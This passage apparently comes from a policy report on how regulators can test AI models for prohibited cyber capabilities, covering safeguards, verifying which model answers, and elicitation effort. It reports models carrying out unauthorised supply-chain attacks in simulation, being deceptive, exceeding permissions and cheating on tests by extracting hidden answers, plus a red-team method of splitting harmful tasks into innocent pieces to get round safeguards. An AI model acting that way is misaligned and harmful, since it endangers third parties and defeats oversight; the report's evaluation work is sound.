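Quoting 40% for the unprotected model means assuming that it would have succeeded as often on the blocked requests as on the others. This is doubtful, because filters don't block requests at random. They may block blunt requests for a complete attack and let through smaller, easier ones, in which case 40% is too high. A filter on replies might instead cut the model off as it starts to write a working exploit. Successes would then be more likely to be blocked than failures, and 40% would be too low.

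Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if the blocked requests were exactly like the others, four successes in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%.

If the law forbids the capability, the four successes are enough to prove a breach, provided they pass the checks described earlier. The safeguards weaken a negative result much more. If all ten runs that got past the filter had failed, the tester could truthfully report "no successes in 100 attempts", and a reader would probably conclude that the true success rate was below about 3%. But ten failures only rule out rates above 26%, and only for the kind of request that gets past the filter. If the filter had stopped all 100 attempts, the test would have provided no information about the model's ability.

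### Telling a refusal from an inability

The simplest improvement is to stop recording every unsuccessful run as a failure. The tester can keep a separate code for each way a run can end:

| How the run ended | What the tester can infer about the model |
|---|---|
| The model tried freely and reached the goal | It has the capability |
| The model tried freely and failed | The success rate may be low under these conditions |
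| The model declined in its own words | Nothing about its ability |
| A filter blocked the request | Nothing, since the model may never have started |
| A filter cut off the reply | Possibly something, if the partial text survives |
| Another model took over | Only what the first model did before the switch |
| A rate limit or suspension ended the run | Only what the model did before that point |

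Coding a response sometimes requires judgement. Anthropic noticed that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse a harmful request and then give closely related details. In one case it wouldn't name a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. A tester who codes this only as a refusal will miss the information that followed, so it is better to record both the refusal and the content.

Charnock and colleagues note that reading a model's written reasoning can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit. If the model works out the correct next command in its reasoning and then decides not to send it, the tester learns that it knew the command. If it spends several pages on the wrong approach, it more likely lacked the ability. Services often hide the full reasoning from ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues also list access to the filters' verdicts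 on each request and reply as a form of grey-box access. With those verdicts, a tester could fill in most of the table without guessing.

Testers can also ask for a helpful-only version, which lets them measure ability without most of the refusals. Anthropic used one for much of its testing on biological and chemical weapons, because "refusal-based underperformance" affected the expert exercises, the uplift trials and the automated tests of help with known weapons. A few refusals can lower a score from above a developer's threshold to below it. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and reports 0.81 for Mythos 5.1 on one of them. If a model averages 0.81 when it doesn't refuse, and refused attempts count as zero, refusing two attempts in 100 would lower the average to 0.79.

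Even a test of a helpful-only version could underestimate the released model's capabilities. Anthropic's helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. It came from an earlier snapshot than the released model, though the company considers it representative. The experts who used it complained of overoptimistic plans and of quantities that turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic says these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the released model.

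"Safeguards off" can mean that the developer turned off the filters, which leaves the weights unchanged and any trained refusals in place, or that it used a helpful-only version, which has few refusals but slightly different weights. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with the filters off, and it reports elsewhere in the same document that the model refused malicious coding requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models. Some refusals could therefore have lowered the cyber scores, though not by much in the Firefox test, where the model succeeded 245 times out of 250.

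If the law prohibits any model from having the capability, that includes a helpful-only version. If that version demonstrated the capability, the developer would be in breach even if the released model somehow lacked it.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) can switch off developers' cyber filters as a trusted testing partner. In its description of a test in July 2026, it says it does this to find out what a model can really do. OpenAI confirms that the institute disabled the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in that test. The institute also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Both conditions differ from those of a typical protected test, so if the model did better than it does for the public, the missing filters might not fully explain the difference.

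On 28 September, UK AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that found unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that the eventual victims depend on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says that the simulated targets were people who maintain open-source software. Astra engaged in these attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

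Each completed attack is evidence that Astra can carry out a supply-chain attack, at least in a simulation. But the share of runs with a completed attack doesn't measure this ability alone, because it also depends on how inclined Astra is to attack without permission. Astra may never have tried in some of the other runs, and it might succeed much more often if asked.

Likewise, Astra may have succeeded more often than previous OpenAI models because it is better at these attacks, more inclined to attempt them, or both. The institute could separate the two explanations by running the same simulation with explicit permission and instructions to attack. If all the models then succeeded equally often, the original gap would mostly reflect inclination.

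Inclinations also vary a great deal between settings. Socket, a software security company, describes another simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra looks safer on that simulation alone, but OpenAI cautioned in a 9 September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

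OpenAI says the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so a customer who tested it by explicitly asking for a supply-chain attack would probably record a failure. Taken at face value, that result would suggest that Astra cannot carry out such an attack, even though it did so without permission in the institute's simulation.

### Should the safeguards count?

Developers can reasonably object that a test without safeguards describes a product that hardly anyone can use. UK AISI acknowledges that its July test conditions did not reflect how the public accesses these models. On this view, testers should measure what an attacker can get from the service with its safeguards on.

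Anthropic reports quite favourable evidence for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to get exploits for publicly documented flaws, and never obtained a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by a third company, Gray Swan, got useful information for two of 200 harmful or potentially harmful queries. Given these results, a regulator would have little reason to treat the service as one that gives exploits to anyone who asks.

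Trajectory Labs found a partial way round the safeguards. In ten sessions, the testers divided a task into innocent-looking pieces and hid the overall goal from Fable 5.1. Four of those sessions eventually produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but checking it would require a comparison with the weaker model working alone. A proper test of a service includes attempts like this to get round the safeguards, because refusals of a few plain requests prove very little.

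Whether the safeguards should count depends on what the law covers. If it forbids offering a service that carries out network attacks, the safeguards should count because they are part of the service. Fable 5.1 might comply while Mythos 5.1, offered without the cyber filters, might not. If the law forbids models that can carry out such attacks, the safeguards are irrelevant, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 must get the same verdict because they have the same weights.

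Anthropic tests the Mythos 5.1 configuration to measure the model's underlying capability and the Fable 5.1 configuration to find out what general users will experience. A result about the service can mislead when someone uses it to answer a question about the model. For example, Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks is about the service, but without the system card's explanation, a reader could easily take it as a claim about what the weights can do.

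Lawmakers who care mainly about the public might still want to know about the unprotected model, because somebody who stole the weights could run them without Anthropic's probe or classifier. The trained refusals would come with the weights, but the thief could train the model further, which Casper and colleagues describe as a way to bring out dormant harmful capabilities. Anthropic lists security controls against theft among its protections for models that might help people make known biological or chemical weapons.

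The developer can also change the safeguards without changing the weights. It might loosen a filter because customers complain about false alarms, extend access to more organisations, or switch the filter off by mistake. Anthropic plans to offer Mythos 5.1 with relaxed cyber safeguards to customers it has verified. A service that complies with the law could therefore stop complying even if the model stays the same. A regulator who approves a service because of its safeguards would have to make the approval conditional on keeping them and require the developer to report changes before they take effect. A finding about the model's capability would still hold after such changes, but a tester can rarely establish that a capability is absent while the safeguards are on.

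## How does a tester know which model is answering?

A test result applies to whichever model produced the replies, under the settings and instructions it had at the time. The developer can change any of these without changing the model name that customers put in their requests. To report that a particular model can or cannot attack the simulated network, a tester therefore has to establish which model produced the replies.

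### Why one name can cover several models

Developers save many snapshots, or fixed versions, of a model during and after training. Some API model names include a snapshot's date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A name without a date may point to whichever snapshot the provider currently prefers, so the same request can reach a different model next month.

Even under a dated model name, some things that affect the replies can change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that providers may modify a model to block a new way round its safeguards, or change the software and hardware that run it. The system prompt, a set of hidden instructions given to the model, can also change. On three occasions in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. xAI blamed two of these changes on rogue employees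 and one on a bad update. A tester who ran some tests before one of these changes and some after it would have tested two different versions of the service under the same name.

Providers also spread requests across many machines. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may send requests to a different variant when the requested one is overloaded. Faults can have a similar effect. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. If every request in a 32-step attack had independently faced that 16% risk, only about 0.4% of runs would have avoided the bugs entirely.

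A provider can save money by compressing a model. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. The compressed copy is usually almost as good, but small losses add up over a long task. Suppose the original passes each step of the 32-step attack 98.4% of the time and the compressed copy 97.4%. The original would finish about 60% of its runs and the copy about 43%.

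### The Llama 4 Maverick case

A developer can also supply a special version of a model for a test. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that ranked it second on LMArena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had got that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download.

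Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect, changed its rules for submissions, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

Meta had a reason to submit a version that did unusually well, whereas a developer facing a test for a prohibited capability would have the opposite incentive and might submit one that does unusually badly. LMArena could check how the experimental version of Maverick differed from the downloadable one by testing both. If Maverick had been a closed model, the site could only have compared the submitted version with whatever Meta chose to offer on its own service.

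### Why identical requests get different replies

A tester can check for a change by saving some prompts and replies, sending the same prompts later, and comparing the new replies with the old ones. Replies differ even when nothing has changed, though, because the service normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

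Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but not all variation. Chauvin and colleagues explain that services process requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation, as does the hardware. When they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average. Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and sent 100 prompts to various commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the replies never matched exactly.

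Testers therefore have to compare collections of replies. A two-sample test is a statistical method for deciding whether two collections probably came from the same source.

### The test by Gao and colleagues

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a two-sample test that needs only the text of the replies. It works as follows:

1. The tester takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asks the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
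2. The tester collects an average of ten replies per passage from a trusted reference, which makes 250 replies, and another 250 from the service under test.
3. For replies to the same passage, a program counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.
4. The program compares how similar the replies are within each collection with how similar they are across the two.

If *S* stands for the average number of matching positions, the difference between the reference and the service is

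*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(reference, service).

Suppose that, on average, two replies from the same collection match at ten positions, and a reply from the reference matches one from the service at eight. Then *D* is 10 + 10 − (2 × 8), or 4. If both collections came from the same model, *D* would be close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the program can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. It reports a difference if the real value is larger than almost all of the values from the shuffled groups.

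Gao and colleagues tried this test on models that they had compressed, or altered by adding a hidden statistical mark to their output. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4%, but the rate was much lower for the mildest form of compression. The researchers also used the test to compare 13 models with each other, using characters instead of tokens. It detected every swap of one model for another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters of the swaps between some closely related models.

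They then tested 31 endpoints, each an address at which a company offers one model, from nine companies that sold access to Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The replies from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. This doesn't show that the company had swapped the model, because different settings or software could also have caused the difference.

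### How well the methods hold up against a dishonest provider

Cai and colleagues asked whether such methods would work against a provider that tries to avoid detection. They tested several ways of telling a model from its compressed copy:

| Method | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | Put identity questions to each version 500 times | Answers gave at most the model's family and developer. Questions about size or compression got a correct answer less than 5% of the time |
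| Train a program to recognise the writing | Used 10,000 training replies from each version | 49% to 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
| Compare exam scores | Simulated a general knowledge exam 100 times | 78.2% for one large Llama 3 model and 77.8% for its compressed copy |
| Use the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues | Mixed 20% of replies from the compressed copy with 80% from the original | About 5% detection, the same as the false alarm rate |

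Programs that identify a model from its writing are much more accurate when the models are less alike. In earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite, such programs were about 98% accurate at telling apart different models and about 80% accurate at telling apart larger and smaller models from the same series. A tester would probably notice if a service replaced its best model with another company's, but might well miss a switch to a compressed copy of the same model.

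Asking a model for its name is especially unreliable because its hidden instructions can specify the answer. When Cai and colleagues told three other companies' models that they were Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, while a cheaper one handles everything else. A tester can make this harder by keeping the prompts secret and mixing them with ordinary requests.

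Identity checks have a further weakness when the tester is studying a prohibited capability. The checks use harmless prompts, which should not trigger safeguards, but a request for a network attack may cause the service to fall back to another model. A service could therefore pass the Wikipedia test every day and still use a different model for the attack. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a two-sample test closer to such a task, which compares how often a model working as an agent chooses each available tool. A tester could adapt this to the simulated network by checking which commands the model tends to try first.

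### Cheap ways to notice a change

A tester can look for changes in a model since last month by comparing the service's current replies with its earlier ones. This requires repeated checks, which can be expensive.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made the checks much cheaper by using token probabilities. Their method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Training changes nearly all of a model's weights, so this request can reveal changes unrelated to the letter "x". In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

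The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

OpenAI's record is encouraging for a tester who uses its dated model names, but it doesn't rule out occasional changes. The 19 endpoints showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of observation. If the method would have caught every change, we can say with 95% confidence that the average rate is no more than about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 28 months.

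Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned probabilities. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that did not provide them in March 2025. In the later paper, Chauvin and colleagues therefore developed a method that uses only text. It looks for prompts where the two most likely first tokens of the reply are almost exactly tied. With the temperature at zero, an unchanged model gives each token about half the time. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, so the model gives the same token every time.

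The method sends each of five such prompts three times and compares the replies with 50 saved ones per prompt. If nothing has changed, all three replies to one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts at once in only about one check in 1,000. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the method scored 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method at that stage scored 0.61, or 0.88 when run at $67 a year.

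The method found eight lasting changes across 53 commercial endpoints in 23 days. Independent evidence confirmed one of them. The provider, Together AI, had announced that it would send requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

These endpoints were cheap, however, and the most capable closed models may be harder to monitor. The method requires the first token the model produces, which for a reasoning model is the start of its reasoning. It failed on two endpoints because they hid the reasoning, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5. For such a service, a tester may have to compare complete replies instead, which costs more.

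None of these methods shows what changed. A new system prompt, a software update and a completely new model can all produce the same test result. A detected change also doesn't mean that the model has become better or worse at attacking networks.

### What is missing when the model is closed

When Gao and colleagues audited the Llama endpoints, they could run Meta's weights themselves, so they knew what genuine replies looked like. Many of the stronger tests need a reference like this. Cai and colleagues consider comparing token probabilities the best software method, but say it cannot work for proprietary models because the tester has no copy to compare with. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, that compares one reply from the service with typically 100 from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, to check whether the service's choice of words looks typical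 of that copy. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run this test on those companies' closed models.

A tester who buys access from a reseller can compare its answers with those from the developer's official API. This check is worthwhile because some resellers mislead people. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Many of these papers' authors worked in countries such as China, where OpenAI does not offer direct access. The study examined 24 endpoints from three of the resellers, and 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its replies to specially chosen questions. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

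A regulator who tested through one of these resellers could easily clear a model it had never queried. Passing the check would provide some reassurance, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove identity and that a service that passes once may change later. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends this kind of audit to 16 models from ten families, including Claude and GPT, and tries to estimate the share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute.

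All these audits take the official API as genuine. When the developer is under suspicion, the tester can compare the service only with the developer's claims and the service's earlier replies. The tester can show that today's service differs from last month's, but not that either one runs the developer's strongest model. If the developer had connected a weaker version from the start, the tester would correctly find no change in every later check. Special hardware could help by proving which model is running, but the developer would have to cooperate.

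### Models that no customer can reach

Some models never appear on an API. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to exceed its permissions. It was also better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing demanding tasks without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. A network attack requires that kind of ability. An outside tester with an ordinary account could at best have reached the weaker GPT-6 Astra.

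On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another model that customers cannot use. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, a single AI agent produced nearly all of the results, each from a single prompt. OpenAI has not named the model or published the prompts, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model is GPT-6.1 Astra, a related model or something else. OpenAI is working on releasing the model but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

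The gap between a company's internal and released models already existed in July 2025. That month, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and that it had no plans to release a similar model for months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

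The manuscripts let outsiders learn something about a model they can't query. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a reader can confirm that they are correct without access to the model. A correct proof of an open problem is good evidence of ability if OpenAI's account of how the model produced it is accurate. The collection is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, and several manuscripts can concern the same problem, so dividing 722 by 4,000 does not give a success rate.

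The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has asked laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that scientists cannot access, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). This lack of access would be a worse problem for a prohibited capability, because a developer that would gladly publish a famous proof has very little reason to publish evidence that it has broken the law.

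A law against possessing a model that can carry out a network attack would apply to GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model, but if every public model failed to carry out one, that would be almost no evidence about either. Lawmakers could limit the law to released models. That would make the law much easier to check, but it would miss cases inside a company, such as the experimental OpenAI model Rai mentions, which accessed an Australian health system database. A law that covers possession needs a complete list of each developer's models, which API testing can't supply.

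### What to record, and when to test again

A report should contain enough detail for somebody else to work out what the tester reached and to notice if it has changed. For each run, the tester should save:

- the exact model name in the request, any model name in the response, and the snapshot date if there is one;
- the date and time, the company that provided the access, and the account's permissions;
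- the temperature, length limits, reasoning settings, tools and any system prompt that the tester wrote;
- every reply in full, including refusals, errors and notices that another model had taken over.

The tester should also collect a few hundred replies to harmless prompts on the same days as the capability test. These replies cost little, and later testers will need them to run a two-sample test against the original service once the developer has replaced it. The prompts are best left out of the published report so that a provider can't prepare for them.

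A success remains valid after the developer updates the model, although the snapshot that achieved it may no longer be available. A failure depends much more on the date of the test, because the next version may succeed.

The monitoring studies give a rough idea of how soon that could happen. The 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If that rate is steady, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing within three months and a 58% chance within a year. These figures come mostly from companies that host downloadable models, and OpenAI's endpoints showed changes less often. The highest rate consistent with OpenAI's record, 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, would mean a 10% chance within three months.

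An annual retest therefore looks too infrequent to keep a negative result up to date. A regulator could instead run a monthly two-sample test and repeat the capability test whenever that test detects a difference or the developer announces an update. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the monthly test would trigger an unnecessary retest about once every eight years. The regulator should also repeat the capability test every few months even without an alarm, since the monthly test can miss small changes and cannot detect changes that affect only dangerous requests.

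## How does a tester know that the model was pushed hard enough?

Suppose a tester has established which model is answering, no safeguard interferes, and nobody is hiding anything, but the model still fails to steal the file from the simulated network. The model may be unable to carry out the attack, or the tester may have given it poor instructions, unsuitable software or too little time.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Honest testers can do it badly without noticing, and their results can then be far too low.

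### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best result was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier work Astra could use. ARC Prize's standard harness let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

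ARC Prize sensibly uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model can do something needs the higher score.

OpenAI had the same problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. Both settings are available through OpenAI's ordinary API.

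OpenAI looked for the cause because the low score made its model look weak. It would have had no such motive in a test for a prohibited capability. But developers do sometimes help testers. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness (METR, 2026).

### What a tester can try

Most elicitation methods are open to anyone with an API account and enough money:

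| Method | What the tester does | Can an ordinary API customer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Rewrites the instructions or adds worked examples | Yes |
| Tools | Gives the model a command line, a search engine or other software | Yes, by running the tools on the tester's own machines |
| Better harness | Manages the model's memory or divides the work among several copies | Yes, though the developer may keep some features to itself |
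| Longer reasoning | Raises the reasoning setting | Yes, up to the highest setting on sale |
| More attempts | Starts again, or lets the model revise a failed answer | Yes, within the rate limits |
| Larger budget | Lets each attempt run for longer | Yes, within the service's limits |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on similar tasks | Only if the developer offers it for that model |

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares methods like these by estimating how much more computing it would have taken in training to get the same improvement. If a model with a new tool performs as well as a model trained with five times the computing and no tool, the tool has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

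Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests. Generating 100 solutions and having a trained checker choose the best had a gain above 26 on a maths test, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so someone with the weights could afford it far more easily than training a new model.

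Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The models they covered are now old. Developers have since started training models to reason before they answer, so today's testers get some of the 2023 gains without doing anything. Recent measurements focus on the effect of letting a model work for longer.

### How results grow with the budget

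Testers usually set a model's budget in tokens, counting both what it reads and what it writes. UK AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, however many runs they did.

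Shorter tasks show a similar effect. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes cyber tests that UK AISI and the company Irregular ran separately with unusually large token budgets. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

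The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. UK AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on its narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

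Extra computing helps much more on some tasks than on others. In a study led by UK AISI, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of using it on seven sets of tasks. Going beyond the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on advanced maths problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.3 points on a medical test.

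Scores also depend on how the tester divides the budget. When the researchers split it among ten separate attempts instead of using it on one long attempt, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On the maths problems, the split added less than 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse. Letting a model resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points with automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it.

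A network attack is probably more like the maths problems, because the model works in a persistent environment and loses its progress if it restarts. It also gets feedback, because it can check whether it has the file. One long run therefore looks like a better use of tokens than ten short ones, but a careful tester would try both.

### Two solved problems, then five

In August 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ran a test with a fixed budget and then continued testing. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and a computer checked every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none.

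The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different harness settings. Across all attempts, it solved five problems. Two of the three new solutions appeared in only one attempt out of three. In total, the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps Astra's official score at 3% because the extra attempts didn't follow the fixed procedure. This is the right way to compare models, but the five solutions from the extra attempts are just as good evidence of what Astra can do as they would have been in the official run. They don't show which change helped, since the budgets, settings and number of attempts all varied.

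Astra also failed in 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, or about three per problem. Three attempts are too few to show that Astra can't solve a problem, so it may have been able to solve a few of the 56.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of proofs by an unreleased model. Twelve of the 17 were problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's tests or that never had a completed second attempt. A different model's success doesn't show that Astra could have solved them, but it does show that a negative finding about "AI" can quickly become outdated.

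Sometimes a tester can draw out an ability just by knowing which question to ask. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that two already released models reproduced one of Astra's results in ordinary chat once people knew to try it. The claim is second-hand, and a model with web access might have found the published proof. If the models did reproduce the result unaided, they had an ability that nobody had drawn out until Astra's result prompted people to try.

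### When the problem is the scoring

Pushing a model harder can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours from the same data, depending on what counted as a success.

The difference came from cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none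 of the three estimates robust.

Astra's two scores on the games came from different harnesses, so they show a difference in elicitation. Sol's three horizons show only how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule, and a larger budget would not have made them agree.

Lawmakers would have to settle this for the network-attack rule before anyone ran a test. A model that gets the file by breaking into the evaluator's scoring software hasn't completed the specified attack. The evaluator should keep the record as separate evidence that the model can break into software, then repair the flaw and run the test again.

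### Why no result tells the tester to stop

A tester can stop after one well-checked success, but after a failure there is always another prompt, harness or budget to try, and no result can show that the next one would also fail.

Testers may be tempted to stop when extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how this can go wrong:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness with retained reasoning and compaction |
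|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the last two increases in reasoning raised Astra's score by 4.5 and 3.4 points. A tester who saw only the results from that harness might have guessed that Astra's limit was below 70%. With the other harness, it scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting.

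Testing has to end at some point, and a regulator can make the stopping point easier to defend by deciding in advance how much effort to put in, plotting results against the budget, using more than one team, or setting the limit below the level the law forbids.

### Fixing the effort in advance

For the network-attack rule, an effort standard might require two harnesses (including the developer's own), 100 million tokens per run, 300 runs without interference from safeguards, and four weeks of work by professional network security testers. If the model never succeeded, the tester could report that it did not complete the attack with that much effort. Another team could check this claim by repeating the work.

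Setting the standard beforehand prevents a tester who hopes for a pass from giving up early, and one who hopes to find a breach from loosening the definition of success. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a structured protocol for elicitation experiments from July 2025, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, covers such experiments in its best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Lawmakers would still have to choose the numbers in the standard.

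Computing may be fairly cheap. UK AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens on its cyber tasks, so 300 runs would cost about $3,000. A 100-million-token attack with a newer model could cost several times as much, and each extra harness would add another set of runs. Skilled people and time may be harder to get. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

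An effort standard is adequate only if nobody who misuses the model will try much harder than the testers did. That becomes less likely as computing gets cheaper. UK AISI based its earlier horizon estimates on 2.5 million tokens per task, a twentieth of the number it used for later ones. A regulator would need to revise the standard regularly, and a model that passed the old one might fail the new one.

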